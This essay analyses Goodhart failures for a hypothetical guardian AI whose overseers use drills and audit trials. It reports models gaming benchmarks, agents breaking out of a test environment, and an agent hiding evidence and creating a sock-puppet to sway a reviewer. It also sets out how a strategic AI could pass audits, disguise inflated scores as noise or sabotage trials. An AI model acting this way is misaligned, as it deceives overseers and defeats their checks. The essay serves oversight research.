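The low rates show that this behaviour need not occur anywhere near 50% of the time, but they also depend on the test. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tied on this one. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an unfinished benchmark on which Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. Overseers would have formed different views of which model to trust depending on which test they had seen.

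Models sometimes do far more than exploit the scoring. InternetUA reports that in July a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute evaluation in which a Claude agent published malicious code to complete its task. When a human maintainer blocked it, the agent hid evidence of what it had done and created a second agent to pose as a user of the software and argue that the request was reasonable.

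That agent came close to degrading oversight, because it interfered with the judgement of the person assigned to check the code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Models that recognise a test

Audit trials work best if the AI behaves the same whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. In a small experiment, peralice gave two models a task with a tempting shortcut, then repeated it with an extra line in the instructions saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut from 34% to 7%. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%.

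If a guardian AI behaved like Fable 5.2 did in this experiment and recognised every audit, there would be a 23% chance that 20 audits revealed no cheating. If it recognised none of them, the chance would be about 1 in 4,000. But peralice calls the work very tentative, as it took a couple of days and this comparison used only one task.

Reading the model's explanations would not have been a safe substitute for checking its work. On the wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 seemed so honest that peralice first suspected the grading software of flagging it by mistake. But the numbers the model gave for its solutions differed slightly from those in its code, and the difference mattered.

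Anthropic also measures test recognition with tools that read a model's internal activity. A judge scores from 1 to 10 how far the model treated the situation as a test, and a score of 6 or more means that this recognition shaped an actual choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the 43% figure and peralice's experiment concern the same system.

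cheema's criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the recognition changed the model's behaviour. In some of those transcripts, the model may have become more careful because it suspected a test, and in others the choice may have been trivial. Overseers need to know the size and direction of the effect, since a model that recognises every drill and behaves the same anyway would cause them no trouble.

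### Is there a hidden aim?

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI on people's ratings of its answers, warned an audience in Toronto that AI could well take over within three years. According to Field's account of the lecture, he reasoned that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as putting the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. This is an expert's judgement about future systems, and nobody could calculate it from today's rates of cheating.

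One good reason to doubt that the cheating reflects a lasting hidden aim is that it often stops when people explain what they want. *Claude Opus 4.5*, a commentary on an earlier Anthropic model, quotes the company's finding that the model used a loophole in a customer-service policy. When the company rewrote the policy to make clear that it meant to rule out every route to the forbidden change, the behaviour disappeared, as one would expect if the model had misread the policy. The extra line in peralice's experiment may have worked similarly, by implying that the shortcut was not acceptable.

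An AI can also cheat openly. *Reward Hacking*, a page of an unofficial summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview reran the same code until it got a good measurement. The model's notes included "Try 8 more runs to get a lucky low". *Overview*, another page of the summary, links some of the model's shortcuts to repeated failure at a task, which would not require any plan that extended beyond the task.

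Even the agent that invented a supporter for its malicious code was deceiving people to complete its assigned task, and a score-maximising AI might do the same. The large differences between developers' models also suggest that training strongly influences the behaviour, though the models differ in other ways too.

Some evidence points the other way. InternetUA reports that, in an Anthropic study from August, models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), suggests an explanation. A model rewarded for enough shortcuts may learn a general strategy of satisfying the evaluator as a goal separate from the task. The survey describes an escalation from superficial tricks, such as writing longer answers, to fabricated reasoning, then to manipulating the judge, and finally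 to tampering with the tests or records.

Good behaviour also does little to rule out a hidden aim, because a strategic AI would stop using a loophole once people had noticed it. Kouremetis's strictest instructions included a threat of failure as well as a request for honesty, so the models may have been responding to either. There is good evidence so far that current models exploit scoring, sometimes deceive people to do so, and in at least one case cheat less when told of a test. The evidence that any of them has a goal that persists from one task to the next is much weaker. A guardian AI could undermine the mandate without such a goal, just by pursuing the scores.

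### An AI that could defeat any test

A drill result is evidence of competence only if an incompetent crew would be less likely to produce it. Suppose the overseers think there is a 50% chance that the AI has trained its crews properly, and properly trained crews pass 95% of drills. If an AI that had neglected the training could get its crews through only 40% of drills, one pass would raise the overseers' confidence to 70%, and ten passes in a row would raise it above 99.9%. If the AI could make untrained crews pass 95% of drills too, a thousand results would leave their confidence at 50%.

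Overseers could not use metrics to hold such an AI to the mandate or to find out whether it was well-meaning. A well-meaning AI could still use them to identify weak crews.

Being able to defeat any test is a strong assumption, however. Faking a result takes effort, and with a difficult enough test the AI might find it easier to train people. Let T be the cost of proper training, F the cost of a convincing fake, and V the value the AI places on people remaining incapable. The AI will train the crews only if

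T + V < F

If training costs 10 (T) and faking costs 25 (F), a score-maximising AI (V = 0) would train the humans. An AI that valued their incapacity at 20 (V = 20) would fake the result. Overseers can raise F with outside examiners and unexpected faults, or lower T by paying for the training, but a more capable AI will tend to lower F again.

Keeping a metric secret might raise F for a while. Garrabrant suggests that secrecy can work against ordinary adversaries but is unlikely to work against a superintelligent one. Christiano has a similar view of better grading. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises his view as being that better grading is useful for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

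The hardest test to fake would probably be one in which the AI had little part. For example, a district could run its own water plant all year without the AI, and anyone could see whether the taps worked. But its residents would give up some of the AI's protection, and their success would not prove that other districts could do the same.

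## Which failures require intent, and how to tell them apart

Suppose the overseers hold an audit trial in a district with excellent drill scores, and the crew cannot restart the water plant. They would want to know whether the AI had planned this, because a mistaken AI needs better information, while a deceptive one may need replacing. The AI may not have planned it, since regressional, extremal and causal failures can all occur when everyone involved, including the AI, wants competent crews. Adversarial failure requires someone with other aims, but that may be an operator or a manager rather than the AI.

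Manheim makes the same distinction in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, an essay that followed the paper with Garrabrant. The essay treats regressional and extremal failures as mistakes of over-optimisation. An AI could limit the damage by optimising less hard and by checking its results against an outside source before it moves beyond familiar conditions. Manheim also describes causal failure as "always a mistake of understanding", which is too strong, because the model in Manheim and Garrabrant's windmill example can be correct until people act on it.

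### Caring, knowing and being free to act

To avoid these failures, an AI has to care about people's unaided competence, know what produces it, and be free to depart from the metric when it conflicts with that competence. An AI could have any two of these and lack the third, so a well-meaning AI can still fail.

An AI that cares about keeping its crews self-sufficient and is free to choose their training may still choose the wrong kind if it doesn't know enough. For example, it may choose the predictable practice that left most of the airline pilots unable to land on the runway. An AI that cares and knows enough but isn't free to change the training may have to keep the predictable drills because the mandate requires a 90% pass rate every quarter. An AI that knows enough and is free but doesn't care maximises the score while understanding exactly what its crews are missing.

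Knowledge may be the hardest of the three to get. Manheim argues that even randomised trials do not fully reveal what causes what unless they cover every combination of factors. If a training course had ten features that the AI could include or leave out, there would be 1,024 possible courses, and testing each on 80 crews would take 81,920 crews. The AI could manage with far fewer if the features worked independently, as many probably would. But surprise drills might help experienced crews and confuse new ones, and a trial that averaged the two would miss this. Trying to keep its impact small doesn't solve the problem either, because the AI has to predict that impact with the same mistaken model.

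If overseers let an AI ignore the pass rate, they can no longer use it to check the AI. A strategic AI would also ask for this freedom and give the same reasons as an honest one. Overseers could first allow it in a few districts, then use audit trials to compare those districts with the rest.

### Four failures and three motives

| Failure | Well-meaning AI | Score-maximising AI | Strategic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
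| Regressional | Occurs. The AI can correct its forecasts for luck but can't remove the luck. | Occurs. The AI has no reason to correct for luck that raises the score. | Occurs, and the AI can worsen it by repeating noisy tests until one goes well. |
| Extremal | Occurs if the AI doesn't know where the score stops tracking competence, or has to meet an extreme target. | Likely. The AI keeps pushing for as long as the score rises. | Likely. The AI can steer drills towards conditions in which scores mean least. |
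| Causal | Occurs if the AI misjudges what teaches people, or a rule prevents it from using what it knows. | Likely whenever teaching is not the cheapest way to raise the score. | Likely, and the AI will try to make the method look like teaching. |
| Adversarial | The AI doesn't cause it, but operators and managers still can. | Possible without deceit, because the AI pursues the overseers' reward at the expense of their goal. | Expected. The AI manages the scores to influence the overseers. |

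Motive matters least in the first row and most in the last. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, goes further, summarising earlier research as finding that the gap between score and quality is "a property of the proxy, not the optimizer's intent". This is right about luck but less convincing about exploitation, since the models in Gray Swan's scenarios differed widely in how often they exploited the same flawed scoring.

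### When overseers choose the AI by its scores

Overseers might also use the scores to decide which AI to keep. Suppose 1,000 districts each have their own guardian AI. All are well-meaning, but they disagree about training. A tenth of them think crews learn best from predictable drills, and their districts pass the annual assessment 90% of the time. The rest prefer varied drills, which prepare crews better, but their districts pass only 60% of the time. Whenever a district fails, the overseers replace its AI with a copy of one whose district passed.

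The odds that a district has an AI of the first kind then grow by a factor of 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5, every year. After six years, more than half the districts would have one, and after ten years about 86% would. In this example, the overseers selected for a mistaken belief. Every AI recommended the drills it believed in, and none misled anyone or tried to survive.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* applies similar reasoning to what happens inside an AI during training. Training strengthens the patterns of thought that lead to rewarded behaviour, and the essay identifies three kinds of motive that would do best. The AI may want high scores or to stay in use. It may want something else and need to stay in use to get it, which would make it a strategic AI. Or it may have a mixture of narrow habits that together produce high scores. If the scoring is flawed, an AI that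 wants only what its developers intended will do less well, because it passes up points that the others take.

Training need not produce one of those three. According to the essay, trainers don't optimise their models arbitrarily hard, and many current models probably finish training without ever trying some of the tricks that would have earned reward. Developers also test models before release using signals not used in training, which puts an AI that only wants reward at a disadvantage.

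Overseers could use audit trials in the same way, but only sparingly. If they replaced every AI that did badly in an audit trial, the trial would become a target, and over time they would select for whatever passes audits.

### How much effort follows the score

Wang and Huang give a formula for how an AI divides its effort when it responds partly to a score and partly to what people really want:

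Weight on a measured skill = λr + (1 − λ)w

Weight on an unmeasured skill = (1 − λ)w

Here w is the skill's true importance, r is the reward the evaluation gives for it, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the score drives the AI. Unmeasured skills earn no reward, so they depend entirely on the second part.

Suppose the AI has 100 days to train a crew in two equally important skills. The drill measures restarting the plant but not keeping it running afterwards. Each skill improves with the square root of the days spent on it, so the first few days help most. With a and b as the weights on the measured and unmeasured skills, the AI chooses the days x and y to maximise

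a√x + b√y, where x + y = 100

Under the best division of time, one more day adds the same weighted benefit to either skill, so a/√x = b/√y, which gives x/y = (a/b)². With w = 1, r = 2 and λ = 0.5, the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, a ratio of 3, so the AI spends nine times as long on restarting as on the unmeasured skill. The unmeasured skill gets 10% of the effort instead of the 50% that its importance justifies.

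| λ | Days on the unmeasured skill | Measured skill | Unmeasured skill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 7.7 | 6.3 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 9.5 | 3.2 | 12.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 10.0 | 0.5 | 10.5 |

An AI that the score influences only slightly does almost no harm in this model. At λ = 0.5, the restart score is 34% higher than at λ = 0, and the crew really is better at restarting, but the crew's ability to keep the plant running has fallen by more than half. In practice the loss would be smaller if practising one skill also taught some of the other, which Wang and Huang allow for.

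Offering less reward for the drill would reduce the distortion. With r = 0.5 instead of 2, restarting still gets 69 of the 100 days, because the other skill earns no reward. So Wang and Huang's statement that a measured skill gets too little effort when its reward is below its true importance doesn't hold here.

The distortion vanishes at λ = 0 only because the AI in the model knows the true importance of each skill. If a well-meaning AI wrongly believed that restarting was three times as important as running the plant, its weights would have the same ratio of 3 as those of the AI with λ = 0.5, and it would also spend 90 days on restarting and 10 on running the plant. A well-meaning AI that knew the true importance of each skill but had to reach a demanding restart target might do the same.

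The overseers therefore couldn't infer an AI's motive from how it divides its effort. Wang and Huang don't claim they could. They treat λ as a description of behaviour and suggest estimating it by comparing what an AI does with and without evaluation. That would help separate a mistaken AI, which should behave the same in both cases, from a score-maximising one. But a strategic AI could spoil the comparison if it recognised when someone was watching.

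### Is luck an example of Goodhart's law?

The table of motives depends on the four categories, which some people have criticised. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an essay from 2019, argues that regressional failure isn't Goodhart's law at all. Goodhart described a pattern that collapses, and Strathern described a measure that ceases to be good, but an imperfect measure can stay exactly as good as it was. Crews that score 90 are still better on average than crews that score 80. The essay suggests keeping the name for failures that go beyond the error any imperfect measure brings.

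The objection is right about the ordinary case, since a drill score indicates the same competence whether or not anyone uses it to choose. But scores are less reliable for ranking the very best districts against each other, so overseers who choose only among those districts have a worse guide. The essay mentions this effect but sets it aside. It also assumes that higher scores always indicate greater competence, which may not be true when errors have heavy tails.

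Overseers need to allow for luck, if only so that they don't mistake it for something worse. They should also be careful with the label "regressional", because people apply it too broadly. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) uses it for a result about AIs that promise to follow a process, such as reading files one at a time, and may then do something else. Nine people could not reliably tell from an AI's words whether it had kept its promise. The words are the same in both cases, so luck is not the problem. If a guardian AI wrote that every operator had restarted a pump, averaging many such reports wouldn't help, and the overseers would need a record of who had touched the pumps.

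### Who counts as an adversary?

The 2019 essay also objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad and depends on who is acting, while at least two of the other categories depend on statistics. It suggests dividing the adversarial category by what is wrong with the incentive.

An incentive may reward the wrong final result, or it may reward the right final result but the wrong steps along the way. In one of the essay's examples, an agent learning to cross a room lost points far more easily than it gained them. Walking out of bounds ended the attempt without a penalty, so the agent learned to leave as quickly as possible. A guardian AI that lost points for every mistake in a drill might similarly learn to end drills early. The essay also describes agents that corrupt the information others use to judge them, as executives did when they inflated earnings to get bonuses. These divisions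 would help overseers more than a single word for all of these failures, because they suggest different repairs.

Manheim replied that failures involving several agents are single-agent failures caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) gives the example of the energy company Enron. An electricity market set prices by a known method, so the owner of a power plant could legally time its maintenance to move prices in its own favour. On this view, "regressional", "extremal" and "causal" describe what went wrong with the number, while "adversarial" describes who caused the failure and why, so a single failure can be both causal and adversarial.

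Several agents can also cause a failure without any conflict between them. Manheim calls this accidental steering. Suppose operators benefit from up to 10 days of drills a quarter, after which exhaustion outweighs the benefit of practice. Separate AIs run the district's water, power and hospitals, and each schedules 4 days of drills for the same people. Each AI is well within the limit, but together they exceed it by 2 days. All three may be well-meaning, and investigators who examined only one of them would find nothing wrong.

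### How far the categories overlap

Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that the variants often occur together, and people who apply them can struggle to choose between them. *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* tries to classify what happens when powerful people find that others agree with them more. It first calls this adversarial, then causal, then regressional, and finally adversarial again.

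A manager who sincerely regards agreement as a sign of good communication might notice that people agree more after each promotion, conclude that power improves communication, and seek more of it. A well-meaning guardian AI could make the same mistake. It might notice that pass rates rise whenever it gains more control over drills, although the only change is that the drills run more smoothly. If it then asked for still more control, its behaviour would look just like that of a strategic AI.

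Mateusz's 2025 *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* instead classifies failures by what the decision-maker got wrong about a system: its structure (what affects what), its functions (how large each effect is and how it changes), or its randomness (how chance varies). At the water plant, an AI would make an error of structure if it thought that priming the pumps taught the crew, an error of function if it assumed that faster restarts were always safer, and an error of randomness if it overlooked the rare faults that produce perfect scores.

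Each of the three errors can arise in three ways, which gives nine types of failure. The AI may have learned something false, the world may have changed since it learned, or its own action may have changed the world. Knowing the type helps in choosing a repair. For example, an AI that learned something false needs better data, while one with outdated knowledge needs newer data.

Mateusz's scheme is less useful for questions of intent because it treats every failure as a mistake. An AI hasn't misunderstood anything if it runs a drill it knows is useless, either because it doesn't care or because a rule requires it. The scheme also treats adversarial failure as a special case of the world changing after the AI has learned about it, so it groups a cheating manager with a change in the weather. With the older scheme, overseers at least have to ask whether somebody was working against them.

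### What the failures would look like in an audit trial

Overseers can learn more from the pattern of gaps between drill scores and audit results than from the size of any one gap. Each failure tends to produce a different pattern, and overseers can look for these patterns by changing one condition at a time.

| Failure | Where the gap appears | What the overseers could vary |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Among high scorers, with an opposite gap among low scorers. It shrinks with repetition. | The number of independent drills |
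| Extremal | At extreme scores, or when several services fail together | The speed of the crews they audit and the services they withdraw |
| Causal | On faults that crews have not rehearsed, even at ordinary scores | The fault, and whether the crew expects it |
| Adversarial | Where a cheat runs the least risk of discovery | Who marks the drills, and how often outsiders check |

Overseers can tell luck from rehearsal by averaging the scores from repeated drills. With the drill error used earlier, the expected gap for a district that averages 90 is 15 points after one drill, 6 after four and less than 2 after 16. But if every crew scores an extra 15 points because it has memorised the drill, averaging more drills won't reduce that part of the gap.

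The overseers could also compare average drill and audit scores across districts. If they choose districts at random, luck should roughly cancel out, because it raises some scores and lowers others. They must not audit only the top scorers, who would do worse the second time even if everyone were honest. If the audit average is lower than the drill average, something besides luck is probably responsible. Suppose the audit and the drill each have an error with a standard deviation of 10 points. About 10 districts would then give an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of 15 points, but detecting a gap of 5 points would take about 65.

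A random sample of districts might miss an extremal failure, because few crews are extremely fast. The overseers would have to find the fastest crews and compare them with crews that worked at an ordinary speed. If the 10-minute crews did much worse in the audit and the 30-minute crews did as well as expected, speed would be the likely cause.

Auditors could look for causal failure by testing the same crew on rehearsed and unrehearsed faults of similar difficulty. The crew that had memorised 20 faults from the manual would handle all of those but only half of the other 180. This test would miss some causal failures. If the AI had taught every crew to stay calm under observation, their audit results might rise along with their drill scores, and the only sign of the failure would be that drill scores had become a poorer guide to which crew was best.

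To test for adversarial failure, the overseers could tell randomly chosen districts that outsiders will check nine drills in ten, and tell the rest that outsiders will check one in ten. If drill scores then fell towards the audit results only where checks were frequent, someone had probably been inflating them. That might be a shift manager rather than the AI. To find out, the overseers could take the AI out of the marking in some districts and the managers out of the scheduling in others, then see which change closed the gap between drill scores and audit results.

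### Why a strategic AI could look innocent

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a more direct test of motive, in which developers credibly offer an AI a high reward for doing something harmful or unproductive. At the plant, the overseers could promise the AI full marks for the quarter if it cancelled all training. A score-maximising AI would accept, even if it knew that the overseers would then try to correct it. A well-meaning AI would refuse, but so would a strategic AI that wanted to keep its position. The overseers could therefore identify the score-maximising AI but could not tell the other two apart.

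A strategic AI could also copy the patterns in the table. Suppose it wants people in five of ten districts to stay dependent on it. It overstates their scores by 15 points and understates scores in the other five by 15, so the average gap is zero and the errors look random. Mateusz warns that when apparent noise is really an adversary's choice, precautions against ordinary noise will probably fail.

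To disguise its errors as luck, the AI would have to give up inflating the average. The disguise would also be hard to maintain. If the overseers held more drills and marked them independently, errors due to chance would shrink but a deliberate error would not. They could also check whether the overrated districts had anything in common, such as doing the fewest hours of manual work. But if the AI knew which drills outsiders would mark, it could respond by being honest in all of them.

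Innocent people and AIs can also look guilty. A well-meaning AI might be more careful when outsiders are present because they could get hurt, and crews might try harder in front of strangers. Scores would then depend on the chance of a check even though nobody had cheated.

*clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* notes that very similar or identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes later, depending on what motivated it. Overseers of a guardian AI have the same problem, because they most need to predict what it would do once it no longer needed their approval. Even without knowing what the AI wants, they could use audit trials to find out which crews are weak and which kind of training helps.

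### The price of an audit trial

Testing people without the AI can harm them. If cutting a district off from its AI carried a 1 in 1,000 risk of a serious accident, the 300 trials needed to detect a fault that affects 1% of drills would carry a 26% risk of at least one. The overseers could make the trials safer by disconnecting only one treatment line, keeping several days of water in storage and having engineers ready to step in. But a crew that knows help is nearby is no longer in the situation the trial is supposed to test.

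Trials also need a supply of unfamiliar faults, because a crew that has faced one can tell other crews about it. If the overseers run out of ideas, they may ask the AI for new faults, and it would then know about them in advance.

A strategic AI would benefit if the trials stopped. It could let one go badly, and an injured operator or a day of contaminated water might persuade the overseers to hold no more. A well-meaning AI might also recommend stopping the trials because it worried about such injuries. Either AI could truthfully say that the trials were dangerous, so the overseers would do well to decide before the first trial how many to hold and what would make them stop.
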